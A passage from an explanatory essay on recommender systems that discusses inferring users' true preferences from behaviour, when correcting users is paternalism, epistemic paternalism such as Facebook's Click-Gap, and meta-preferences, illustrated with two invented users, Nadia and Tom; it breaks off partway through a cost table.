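A system might also learn what people value from their behaviour if it had a good enough theory of their mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed this approach in 2016 by modelling people who plan on the basis of false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards, then inferring their preferences from their choices.

For example, suppose one more video at 1 a.m. gives Nadia 3 units of enjoyment immediately and 12 units of tiredness at 9 a.m. She divides the value of anything *h* hours away by 1 + *h*, which is called hyperbolic discounting. At 11 p.m. the enjoyment counts for 3/3 = 1 and the tiredness for 12/11 = 1.09, so she plans to stop. At 1 a.m. the enjoyment counts for 3 and the tiredness for 12/9 = 1.33, so she keeps watching. A system that modelled Nadia as always choosing consistently would infer from her viewing that the video was worth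 the tiredness. A system that modelled her discounting, and had data on her plan, could infer that the tiredness matters more to her than the enjoyment.

False beliefs work similarly. Someone who walked to a restaurant without knowing it had closed still wanted to eat there. When Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same choices as their model, people also explained some of the choices by temptation or ignorance.

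The designer still has to decide what counts as a mistake and which mistakes to include. Nadia's discounting could be an error, or it could reflect how much she really cares about tomorrow. The system also needs some record of her plan, which her viewing alone doesn't provide.

### Combining many partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong set out a more ambitious plan in a 2019 research agenda. He starts from "partial preferences", the judgments people make while imagining a limited situation, such as preferring a quiet evening to a noisy one. His procedure would collect many of these, partly by asking short hypothetical questions, and put them on a common scale. It would then weight them by their strength and by what the person thinks of them, and combine them into one utility function. Armstrong doesn't expect a uniquely correct answer, but aims for a function good enough to avoid terrible results.

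Suppose positive scores count towards watching after midnight and negative scores count against it. Nadia's desire for the next video scores 4, her wish to unwind scores 1 and her wish to be rested scores −4. The total is 1, so the function ranks watching above stopping. But Nadia disowns her desire for the next video. If the designer therefore halves its weight, the total becomes 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, and the function ranks stopping above watching. Any weight below 75% of the original gives a negative total, and the procedure doesn't specify which weight is correct. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, warn that a weak preference about one's own preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

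### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no amount of behavioural data can separate a person's preferences from their irrationality without further assumptions.

| What Nadia values | How she chooses | What she does at 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Watching 1, sleeping 0 | Takes the option she values more | Watches |
| Watching 0, sleeping 1 | Takes the option she values less | Watches |

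The first line implies that the videos are good for her and the platform should supply more, while the second implies that they are bad for her and it should help her stop. Watching her for another year would not help us decide between them, because whatever she chooses, we can reverse both her assumed values and the way we assume she chooses and get the same behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the perverse explanation is barely more complicated than the rational one. A realistic description, in which Nadia is sensible about most things but impulsive when tired, is more complicated than either.

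People solve this problem every day by making assumptions about each other. If a friend curses after missing a train, we don't wonder whether they wanted to miss it, because we assume that people mostly pursue what they value and that regret is a sign of a mistake. These assumptions are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that they have to come from outside the data, but they can still be better than the perverse ones.

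A platform also cannot avoid these assumptions by listening to what people say. Nadia's statement that she wants to stop is itself behaviour, and it counts as evidence only if we assume that she generally says what she wants. Each method described above relies on an assumption of this kind.

| Method | Assumption that turns data into value |
|---|---|
| Two selves | The reflective self has the real preferences |
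| Enrichment and temptation | Ratings reflect value more than choices do |
| Return visits | Value brings people back for longer than impulse does |
| Surveys | The chosen question asks about what matters |
| Stated values | People want feeds that express the values they name |
| Modelling mistakes | The listed biases are errors, not preferences |
| Partial preferences | The designer has weighted them properly |

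Designers can partly test some of these assumptions. They could check whether people who rate a video highly are still glad a week later that they watched it. But they would then be assuming that the later judgment is better.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

Correcting someone's errors seems to presuppose that consistent preferences would remain once the errors were gone. In 2016 the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised this idea, which they call preference purification. They argued that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in this inner agent.

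In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer chooses cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, the customer might still feel more like eating cake when they see it first, and this feeling would not violate any rule of reasoning. If so, an economist has no true preference between cake and fruit to recover. Nadia's liking for videos may likewise depend on whether she is at breakfast or in bed, without either feeling being a mistake.

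The objection is strong against a platform that claims to know what a perfectly rational Nadia would watch, but it matters less if the platform only acts on a specific complaint. Nadia says she wants to stop at midnight and fails, and a system can use that information without assuming that her other preferences are consistent. Similarly, most people in the Digital Addiction experiment set limits on their own apps and kept them. Anwar and colleagues take a similarly modest position, leaving open whether enrichment means long-term benefit, stated preference or something else, although someone has to choose a definition before the system can run.

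More broadly, a utility function may not be able to represent what people value at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argued in 2024 that people often form preferences from values and reasons that a single score leaves out, and that some values can't be traded off at a fixed rate. Tom may care about both loyalty to his friends and fairness to his opponents, without any amount of one making up for a lack of the other. In an example from Stray and colleagues, a recommender that infers a user may have a disease could help that person get treatment early, but would also invade their privacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people they affect have agreed on.

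One defence of utility functions is that a feed has to put some video first, so it makes trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down. A function that ranks tonight's videos need not represent everything Nadia cares about. Designers can also combine it with fixed rules that apply however high a video scores, such as never autoplaying after her chosen bedtime. These are good reasons to use a rough score within limits, and not to let a system maximise it as if it captured everything that is good for someone.

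### Where "healthier" becomes a value judgment

For Nadia, the designer's judgment is about which of her wishes to trust. Stopping is the better outcome if her wish at 1 a.m. gets less weight than her wishes at 11 p.m. and at breakfast, but it might not be if that wish gets full weight. After that, the rest is mostly estimation. The platform doesn't need a view on whether quarrels are worse than guitar lessons, because a "healthier" feed is one that brings her closer to her own plan. She could also choose the weights herself if the platform asked her at a calmer time.

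Reweighting Tom's wishes would change little, because they all favour the hostile videos. A corrected utility function could lower those videos' scores only if some of the beliefs behind his wishes were mistaken. Suppose he values a video about rising crime at 6 because he believes its figures, but would value it at 1 if he knew they were false. He values a documentary at 4. If the platform estimates the probability that the figures are true as π, the video's expected value to a better-informed Tom is 6π + 1(1 − π) = 1 + 5π. The documentary should rank higher if π is below 60%.

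If the video makes a claim that someone can check, official statistics may give the platform good grounds for a low π. They can't supply a π for the claim that Tom's opponents are contemptible, so a platform that marked that belief as an error would be making a value judgment. Idealised preferences are usually defined as those a person would have with full information and time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues point out that even this definition depends on how people want their preferences to be formed. Some people think their truest preferences appear when they are emotional.

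Tom might also learn the correct crime figures and still want the hostile videos just as much. His utility function would then contain no factual error to correct. A platform might rank the videos lower anyway to protect the people they attack, but it could not honestly describe that as giving Tom what he really wants.

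## When correcting a user is paternalism, and when it is wrong

A platform might rank hostile videos lower in Tom's feed for his own good or to protect the people targeted in them. He would see the same feed either way, but only the first motive is paternalistic, and the two need different justifications.

### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his definition, one person treats another paternalistically by doing something if:

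- it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented to it;
- the only reason for doing it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

People who don't know about an interference have not consented to it, so a covert change to Tom's feed meets the second condition even if he never complains. The first condition is harder to apply. In one of Dworkin's examples, a wife hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty. A similar doubt applies to a feed, because the platform has to put its videos in some order and Tom can still search for the ones it ranks lower.

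| What the platform does | Its reason | Is it paternalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Nadia how often she watched past 1 a.m. | To help her | No, because it does not interfere |
| Closes her feed at a time she chose | To help her | No, because she consented |
| Closes her feed at midnight without asking | To help her | Yes |
| Closes her feed at midnight without asking | To satisfy a regulator | No, because of the reason |
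| Ranks hostile videos lower for Tom without asking | To improve his character | Yes, if this interferes with his autonomy |
| Ranks hostile videos lower for Tom without asking | To protect the people they attack | No, because of the reason |

Nadia would find her feed closed whether the platform wanted to help her or to satisfy a regulator. So whether an intervention is paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

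Soft paternalism, a term from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, permits interference only when a person may not be acting voluntarily or may not know the facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man who speaks only Japanese is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in words. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knew about the damage, but would let him cross if he did and still wanted to. A hard paternalist might stop him even then. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* describes soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial and hard paternalism as very controversial.

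Paternalists also differ over whether they may correct only the means people choose or also their ends. Dworkin imagines someone about to jump out of a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, he is mistaken about the means to his end, and a means paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only an ends paternalist may restrain him. A means paternalist would help Nadia get the sleep she wants, while an ends paternalist might decide that she should want to read novels instead.

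A nudge, a concept popularised by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is an example. Thaler and Sunstein call their approach "libertarian paternalism", but Dworkin replies that many nudges do not interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, so "benevolence" would be more accurate. Moving gripping videos down Nadia's feed at midnight is a nudge, but closing the feed is not, because it removes an option.

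### Manipulation and harm to other people

Paternalism depends on why someone interferes, while manipulation depends on how they do it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. *Recommended Selves* describes one account, on which manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to serve the manipulator's ends. Its example is a leaked Facebook strategy document, which suggested that the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook could then have targeted adverts at them in those moments.

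On that account, a platform that shows Nadia quarrels at 1 a.m. because she is too tired to stop is manipulating her. This is not paternalism, because it isn't for her benefit. Openly closing her feed at midnight is paternalism without manipulation. A platform could also do both by secretly filling her feed with dull videos so that she thought she was getting sleepy, which would be dishonest even if the platform meant well.

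Protecting other people may be a better reason than paternalism for changing Tom's feed. A platform that acts to protect the people attacked in the videos he watches does not have to show that Tom would be better off, but it does need evidence that the videos lead to harm. The largest trial of calmer feeds reduced people's dislike of their opponents but had no significant effect on their support for partisan violence. The case for intervening is therefore stronger with videos that encourage harassment than with videos that only express contempt. Protecting others also gives the platform little reason to single Tom out, because a video that encourages harassment is dangerous whoever watches it.

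A company can be paternalistic towards viewers even when it acts only against the people who make the videos. Dworkin uses "impure paternalism" for cases such as a ban on making cigarettes, which interferes with manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. Demoting a creator's videos to protect willing viewers would be impure paternalism too.

### The case for intervening

A platform that wants to intervene for a user's own good, without consent, could argue from five premises:

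1. Its diagnosis of the problem is reliable.
2. The user does not endorse the choices it wants to change.
3. The change would help by the user's own standards.
4. Nothing milder would do.
5. This company may be the one to act.

The second and third premises limit the argument to soft paternalism about means. Someone who defended hard paternalism or paternalism about ends could drop them, but would then have to explain why a company's view of a good life should override an adult's. Mill placed the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind. In his earlier essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin argues that Mill's utilitarian reasoning supports only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. If all five premises were true, they might overcome that presumption.

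The diagnosis is weak if it rests on viewing records alone, because most people flagged for a rare problem do not have it. *Recommended Selves* lists several reasons why someone might stay on a video for twelve seconds, including hating it and stopping to listen to a spouse. Nadia has also said she wants to stop, which is much better evidence, but the platform has nothing similar for Tom. Doctors act on uncertain diagnoses too, but they normally tell patients what they suspect, and the patients can correct them.

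Following Mill's bridge example, a platform could pause Nadia's feed once and ask whether she wants to carry on. The same pause would take a few seconds from the nurse who enjoys watching after a late shift, and the platform would get some evidence of whether each user wants to continue. Soft paternalism can therefore begin with weaker evidence of a problem than hard paternalism, because the interference helps check whether there is one.

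Nadia also fits the second premise fairly well. She resembles two characters in Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017): a smoker who can't quit and a student who drinks more than she would like. They welcome help both before and after they get it. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. His question covered food, smoking, drink and saving, so we can't infer that 70% would disown their late-night scrolling.

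A critic could reasonably say that Nadia's choice at 1 a.m. is voluntary, since she knows what time it is and nobody is making her watch. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as applying only when a person's choice is not "substantially voluntary", and tired adults make many voluntary choices. If Nadia tells the platform that she wants to carry on, a soft paternalist should usually let her. Soft paternalism therefore supports a pause but not a locked feed. To justify a lock, the platform would need either an argument for hard paternalism or a request Nadia made earlier in the day.

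Tom endorses what he watches, so the second premise fails for him unless something has undermined his endorsement. False information could do so, as when he watches a video because he believes its invented crime figures. A soft paternalist may then tell him the figures are false, but must leave the choice to him. It is harder to say whether the feed's influence undermines his endorsement, because friends and newspapers shape people's views too. Dworkin discusses a possible test for nudges, under which an influence limits people's autonomy if, once they knew about it, they would reject it and it would stop working. The platform could tell Tom that it had shown him hostile videos because they kept him watching. If he didn't mind, the platform would have no reason under this test to discount his endorsement.

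The third premise relies on what Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* calls an internal standard, one drawn from the person's own way of evaluating things. Sunstein compares this kind of help to a GPS device, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. Helping Nadia to sleep meets the standard. Correcting false crime figures for Tom meets it if he cares about accuracy, but making him warmer towards his opponents meets it only if he already wants to be.

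*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) extends the earlier objection about "purified" preferences to Thaler and Sunstein. The objection again has less force if the platform relies only on Nadia's specific wish to sleep. But even by her own standards, it can be disputed whether an intervention serves her ends. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 if nudged. Whether the nudge serves that person's ends depends partly on whether it is irrational to care less about one's future self, which philosophers and economists dispute. The same question arises when Nadia gives less weight to how tired she will be the next morning.

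Pettigrew also notes that some people would rather make their own mistakes than make better choices under someone else's influence. So the platform should consider whether Nadia would be glad it intervened, not only whether she would be glad to have slept.

The fourth premise is hard to establish because platforms have rarely tried the milder options properly. In the Digital Addiction experiment, limits that people set for themselves cut their use by 16%. A platform can't claim that it needs to close Nadia's feed if it hasn't prominently offered her such a limit. Milano and colleagues warn, however, that user controls can shift responsibility onto people who can't manage them in practice. A tool buried in a settings menu isn't a real alternative. If Nadia has given up trying to control her use, a default bedtime she can switch off might help her and would still be milder than a lock. For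 Tom, the milder option is to rank hostile posts lower in everyone's feed.

Two other arguments seem to make intervention much easier to justify. They come before the question of whether this company may be the one to act, which needs a longer answer.

### Does every ranking interfere equally?

Defenders of nudging point out that any arrangement of options makes some choices more likely than others. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a recommender has to put some video first. If the platform will influence Nadia whatever it does, choosing an order that is good for her might seem to add no interference.

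Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, argues that no particular arrangement of a feed is a moral baseline to which users are entitled. A platform that moves gripping videos down at midnight therefore has no more to justify than one that moves them up. Ranking by engagement is also a choice, so this is a good reply to anyone who thinks the platform should leave the feed alone.

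Some influence is unavoidable, but influences can differ in kind. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, but doesn't have to study each customer and rearrange the counter as that person approaches. Suppose one recommender system ranks hostile posts lower for everyone, while another infers that Tom is becoming an extremist and picks whatever will change his mind. Both might show Tom the same feed today, but tomorrow the second could remove an accurate report he valued because something else would change him faster. Since the platform could use the first system, it can't defend the second as unavoidable.

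The argument also applies only to the order of the feed. No platform has to close at midnight, so forcing users to stop then is an additional interference, regardless of how it ranks the videos.

Random influence is not necessarily better than deliberate influence. Dworkin asks whether customers choose more autonomously if a manager arranges the food at random than if the manager chooses the same arrangement on purpose. The answer is unclear, but a manager who acts on purpose can at least explain the choice to customers and listen to their objections.

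### Will the user be grateful?

A platform might concede that Tom would object now to being steered, but predict that he will be grateful later. Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves", seems to support the platform's reasoning if people judge after the nudge.

Sunstein recognises that an intervention can produce the approval used to justify it. In one of his examples, an automatic enrolment scheme gives Mary a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. Had the scheme given her an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. The designer therefore can't use her approval to choose between the plans. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever way they choose. Sunstein also cites the end of Orwell's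 *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, but still considers later approval relevant because it rules out interventions that people end up disliking. That is a weak safeguard against a recommender, which can influence both what users choose and whether they later approve.

Pettigrew tests the gratitude argument with two people whom a government might nudge to adopt a child. The figures show how much each person would value the two possible lives before and after adopting.

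| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Happy Parent doesn't want a child but would be grateful afterwards, so a test based only on later approval would allow the government to nudge them into parenthood. Pettigrew thinks this is wrong as a general rule, because the government would be changing someone's ends and then using the new ends to justify itself. Requiring approval both before and after would rule out this nudge, but it would still allow one for Unhappy Parent, who prefers parenthood at both times. That nudge leads to a life this person values at 12 instead of one they would have gone on valuing at 120.

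Pettigrew solves this by scoring each outcome with the weighted average of selves described earlier, using the person's own weights. Suppose both people give their present self three-quarters of the weight. For Unhappy Parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 and remaining without a child scores 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. For Happy Parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38 and remaining without a child scores 12. Pettigrew also requires the nudge to pass with the weights the person would use afterwards. Happy Parent's nudge does, so he considers it legitimate after all.

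Approving of Happy Parent's nudge is worrying for the same reason as in Bob's case. If parenthood stood for a life of political hostility, the same figures would support making Tom hostile. Pettigrew would let the January Tom give no weight to a future self whose values he found morally abhorrent. But the platform would have to guess whether Tom would give that self no weight, and Pettigrew acknowledges that many people have never decided on such weights. If the platform relied on its own opinion of hostility, it would be choosing Tom's ends for him.

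Gratitude is better evidence for an intervention when it comes from a wish the person already had. If Nadia is glad at breakfast that she stopped, she is applying the standard she held the evening before. But if Tom is glad after six months of steering, his gratitude may come from values the steering gave him. Another test is whether the person would have been just as grateful for the opposite intervention. Tom is already glad of the hostile videos, and a calmer Tom might be just as glad of calmer ones, so his gratitude is not a reason to prefer either.

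### Who is the company to interfere?

Even if an intervention would help Nadia, the decision might not be the company's to make. Donohue gives the example of a mother who makes her young son wear a coat in freezing weather, which is within her authority. But if he has two equally warm coats and she insists on a particular colour, she seems controlling, because the colour is his to choose. On this view, paternalism is wrong when it takes over a decision that belongs to someone else.

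Donohue argues that if anyone may make such decisions for another person, it is someone in a caring relationship with them, such as a parent, and that a company profiting from its users has no such relationship. A company that earns money from attention also has a motive to choose measures that look caring but change little. For example, TikTok reportedly planned to reconsider its 60-minute prompt if the prompt reduced use too much.

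If the company's ranking has helped to keep Nadia awake, the company owes her more than a stranger would. Lawson's *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy* mentions a California case in which a jury held Meta and Google liable for fuelling a young woman's childhood addiction to their platforms. It would be perverse to say that a company that caused such harm has no standing to stop causing it.

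These two considerations conflict less if we distinguish stopping a harm from managing the person who suffers it. A host who keeps refilling a guest's bowl of potato chips should stop, but that doesn't entitle the host to plan the guest's diet. A platform may turn off autoplay late at night and stop favouring videos that hold Nadia's attention against her wishes, but it would need a further justification to impose a bedtime. It may also stop giving hostile posts extra reach in Tom's feed, but having done harm doesn't entitle it to select videos that will make him more moderate.

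Drawing this line requires an estimate of what the ranking added. The company doesn't need a neutral feed for comparison, because the question is what its own choices caused, not which feed Tom was entitled to. A chronological feed would give a rough comparison, but it would miss lasting effects, such as the accounts he followed because of the algorithm.

Donohue adds that control over a feed on a platform as large as Facebook does not belong to the company alone. Donohue's tentative reasons are that the platform affects what a large part of society believes, that some people have no other way to reach friends or customers, and that users helped to build it. Donohue does not work out how users, society and the company should share the decision. If the reasons are sound, even a company with a duty to repair harm should not decide alone how to repair it.

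### Steering what people believe

Epistemic paternalism aims to improve people's beliefs. Joshi's *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* takes the central example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a judge keeps some evidence from a jury, such as hearsay or details of a defendant's past crimes, because the jurors are more likely to reach the truth without it. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends epistemic paternalism, defines it as interfering with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, to make them epistemically better off, meaning that they improve in at least one respect, such as the proportion of their beliefs that are true, and get worse in none.

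Philosophers have argued over whether Facebook acted paternalistically when it introduced Click-Gap, a change to its ranking, in April 2019. Click-Gap compared how many clicks a website got from Facebook with how many it got from the rest of the internet. Suppose a newspaper gets 50,000 clicks from Facebook and 45,000 from elsewhere, while a hoax site gets 50,000 from Facebook and only 1,000 from elsewhere. The newspaper has a gap of 5,000 and the hoax site a gap of 49,000, so Facebook would rank links to the hoax site lower. Because Click-Gap didn't check whether articles were true, it could also penalise a reliable small publisher that found most of its readers on Facebook.

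Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, argue that Click-Gap was justified epistemic paternalism because nobody affected could reasonably reject it. They contrast it with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook filtered emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether moods spread. Users could reasonably reject the experiment because Facebook made them its subjects without giving them a chance to consent. Click-Gap affected people who wanted to see fake news, but it did not use them in this way. Facebook had announced its campaign against fake news, and everyone could still post and follow whatever they liked.

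Castro and colleagues acknowledge that Click-Gap is not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because they think it interferes with neither liberty nor autonomy. They prefer the philosopher Shane Ryan's definition, under which someone acts paternalistically if they act regardless of what they think another person wants, and only because they judge that doing so may advance that person's ends. Ryan's example is a mother who buys her adult son a smoke alarm without asking him, because she knows he would refuse.

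Donohue argues that calling Click-Gap paternalistic would force us to accept either that technology companies may treat users paternalistically or that they should do nothing about misinformation. Donohue rejects both and blames Ryan's definition of paternalism. Under that definition, a driver who stops at a red light purely for a pedestrian's sake, whatever the pedestrian wants, is acting paternalistically. It also implies, strangely, that a company's ethics committee could remove the paternalism from Click-Gap by adopting it for profit and ceasing to care about users. Donohue would instead ask whose decision the change is, and thinks companies should care about their users' well-being.

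Both sides consider Click-Gap acceptable, so their disagreement is partly about words. But it also affects what a platform could do next. Castro and colleagues conclude that many epistemically paternalistic policies should be a permanent feature of the internet. Donohue worries that this leaves power in the wrong place. That worry is more serious for Tom than for the average user, because a general permission to improve his beliefs would allow much more than a rule about websites with suspicious traffic.

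Joshi raises another difficulty, which does not depend on autonomy. Hiding evidence about one question can damage someone's beliefs about another. In Joshi's murder story, Mustard knows that Wadsworth is the killer. He doesn't tell Peacock that Scarlett left the house that evening, in case Peacock wrongly suspects Scarlett. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. But she also knows about Scarlett's debts and job in insurance, and if she had known that Scarlett left the house, she would have realised that Scarlett was Wadsworth's partner in a fraud.

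To avoid such spillovers, a paternalist needs to know both the subject and what else the other person knows. A platform knows what Tom has watched but little about what he has read or heard elsewhere. Joshi cites research showing that partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that more politically active people are more likely to do so. The employees who are keenest to correct Tom may therefore understand him least. The risk is greatest if a platform hides accurate reports because Tom might misread them, and much smaller for invented figures, which rarely help anyone learn something true.

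A courtroom also has protections that most feeds lack. Jurors know that judges exclude some evidence, the rules are public, and lawyers can challenge a ruling. Epistemic paternalism could justify ranking Tom's invented crime figures lower, especially if the platform added similar protections. It can't justify making him warmer towards his opponents, because warmth is not a belief that can be true or false. Epistemic paternalism may also not work very well on Tom. Castro and colleagues suspect that light measures like Click-Gap do little for people who have learned to distrust outside sources, and a heavier measure would be easier for users to reject.

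### Younger users

If Nadia were 13, much of the case for intervening would be easier to make. Mill reversed the burden of proof for children, so anyone who opposes paternalism towards them has to give a reason. A platform could turn off autoplay at night without waiting for a child to say she wanted to stop. Its duty to avoid harm would also be stronger, because a child is less able to recognise how the feed is affecting her.

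A user's youth does not give the company a parent's authority, however. If a 13-year-old can't decide for herself, her parents have a better claim to decide for her than a business that profits when she stays awake. Even their authority has limits. Parents can insist on sleep, just as they can insist on a coat in freezing weather, but a 15-year-old's political opinions are more like the coat's colour, which parents should let the child choose. A platform could shield a young Tom from videos that encourage violence, but it should not decide which party he grows up to support.

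Later gratitude is an even poorer guide for children, because they have fewer settled values and might grow up to approve of many different upbringings. Their own plans also deserve more respect as they get older. A default bedtime that only a parent can change may suit a 12-year-old, but a 17-year-old should probably be able to change it alone.

### What makes an intervention unacceptable

Secrecy counts heavily against an intervention, and platforms can often avoid it. Dworkin describes an office where someone hung a picture of eyes above the coffee pot. Workers paid for their coffee more often, although most had not noticed the picture or connected it with payment. A health warning on a cigarette packet is different, because anyone can see what it is for. Openness does not necessarily make a nudge less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option worked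 just as well when people knew why the researchers had chosen it. Some people may resist once they know, but if Tom would reject a change to his feed on learning about it, that is a reason not to make it secretly.

An intervention is also harder to defend the more it tries to change people's goals. Company employees may not notice when they are doing this. Dworkin cites experiments in which people on the left supported nudges illustrated with liberal aims and opposed the same nudges illustrated with conservative ones, while people on the right did the reverse. Employees who want to make Tom more moderate should therefore ask whether they would accept the same method from a company that wanted to make them more conservative.

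Interventions that are hard to reverse need a stronger justification. If the platform wrongly pauses Nadia's feed, she loses part of an evening. If it wrongly steers Tom for six months, he may have new friends, follow different accounts and no longer hold the views that would have made him object. Switching the system off would not undo these changes. A platform that is unsure of its diagnosis should therefore prefer short measures and check the results before continuing.

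Finally, people need a way to challenge what the platform does. Donohue doubts that users have a strict right to opt out of measures like Click-Gap, because misinformation would keep spreading if enough people did. That reason does not apply to a measure meant only to help Nadia, so she should be able to turn it off. Tom may not be entitled to an exemption from a rule that protects other people, but if the platform has mistaken an accurate report for a false one, he should be able to appeal to someone who can restore it.

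## Consent, user controls and preferences about preferences

If Nadia asks an app to close her feed at midnight and it does, the company is not being paternalistic, because she consented. The same could be true of slower changes to users' tastes and opinions. Users could tell a platform how they want these to develop, as well as what they want to watch tonight, and the platform could help them without putting its judgment above theirs.

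To do this, the platform would need to know their meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences. Nadia has one if she wants the next video at 1 a.m. and wishes she didn't want it.

### The unwilling addict

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used addiction to explain wishes like this in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". His unwilling addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, and Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully blame "a force other than his own" (quoted on a Pomona College course page). Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same conflicting desires but no preference between them, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2019).

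A recommender that ranks by engagement treats every user as a wanton, someone who has no preference about which of their desires they act on. It records what users choose, but not whether they wanted to act on the desire behind that choice.

Nadia might want to stop watching at night, or she might want to lose the desire to watch. The philosopher Greenspan, a former smoker, recalls objecting to smoking because of its ill effects, but not to the desire to smoke. If Nadia feels the same way, closing her feed at midnight would give her all she asked for, while reranking it for months to dull her taste for short videos would go beyond her request.

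### Learning how people want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender can't respect people's autonomy without learning their meta-preferences. They criticise the penalty for induced preference shifts described earlier, because it discourages welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. They classify preferences by whether the person is content to have them. The examples in this table are invented.

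| | Nadia likes it | Nadia dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| She is content with that | "Righteous pleasure": guitar lessons | "Righteous hatred": cruel pranks |
| She wishes it were otherwise | "Guilty pleasure": strangers quarrelling | "Guilty hatred": exercise videos |

On this view, a feed that taught Nadia to enjoy exercise might help her, while one that taught her to enjoy cruel pranks would not. People can also have preferences about how they change. Someone may be happy to change their mind through reading and talking to friends, but object to a company deliberately causing the same change. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening, so telling users about an influence without getting their permission is not enough.

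One proposal is that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. But film classifiers only need to describe the film, while no platform can reliably predict how one video will change one person. Few people would want to answer a question before each of several hundred videos a day, either. Asking about a general policy would be more practical. A platform could ask users whether they want it to choose political videos based on how long the videos hold their attention, and tell them what experiments have found about such feeds.

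Ashton and Franklin also propose showing people what the system has learned about them. If it has inferred that a user likes 1970s musicals and the user says this is wrong, it can treat the viewing as an anomaly. Nadia would need a different option, because the system has correctly inferred that she watches quarrels. If she could only choose "correct" or "incorrect", she would have to either approve of the habit or deny it. A third choice, "correct, but I don't want this", would let her tell the system to expect her to watch quarrels but not to treat her watching as a request for more.

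### Nadia's midnight limit

Suppose that at lunch Nadia sets the app to close her feed at midnight, and it does. At 12.30 a.m. she asks it to lift the limit. The app could refuse, agree at once, or make her wait ten minutes if she accepted that rule when she set the limit.

If a recommender system refuses to lift a limit that a user set earlier, it is treating the limit as a Ulysses contract, in which people ask others to hold them to a decision even if they later object. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients make similar agreements while they are well, asking doctors to treat them in a later episode even if they refuse treatment then.

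The argument for refusing is that Nadia set the limit because she expected to want more videos after midnight, so her request at 12.30 is what she asked the app to ignore. If the app lifts the limit as soon as she asks, the limit is only a reminder, and she wanted something stronger. People who bind themselves in this way are using their autonomy, just as they do when they put savings in an account they can't easily reach.

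However, people can normally withdraw their consent. A patient who agrees to an operation on Monday may refuse it on Tuesday. By 12.30 Nadia may also have learned something new, such as that her employer has cancelled her morning meeting. The comparison with psychiatry is weak, because a severe episode can destroy someone's ability to judge what is good for them, while Nadia is only tired. But an app that wrongly refuses her does much less harm than a doctor who wrongly forces treatment on a patient.

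If the app makes Nadia wait before lifting her limit, it doesn't have to decide which of her requests expresses what she really wants. An impulse may fade during a ten-minute wait, but a good reason, such as a cancelled meeting, will remain. In an invented example, Nadia asks to lift the limit on 20 nights. Judging each request the next morning, she decides that 16 were impulsive and four had a good reason. An impulsive session does her 10 units of harm, being shut out when she has a good reason does 15, and having to wait when she has a good reason does 2. She gives up during the wait on 12 of the 16 impulsive nights.

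| What the app does | Cost on impulsive nights | Cost on nights with a good reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 4 × 15 = 60 | 60 |
| Lifts the limit at once | 16 × 10 = 160 | 0 | 160 |
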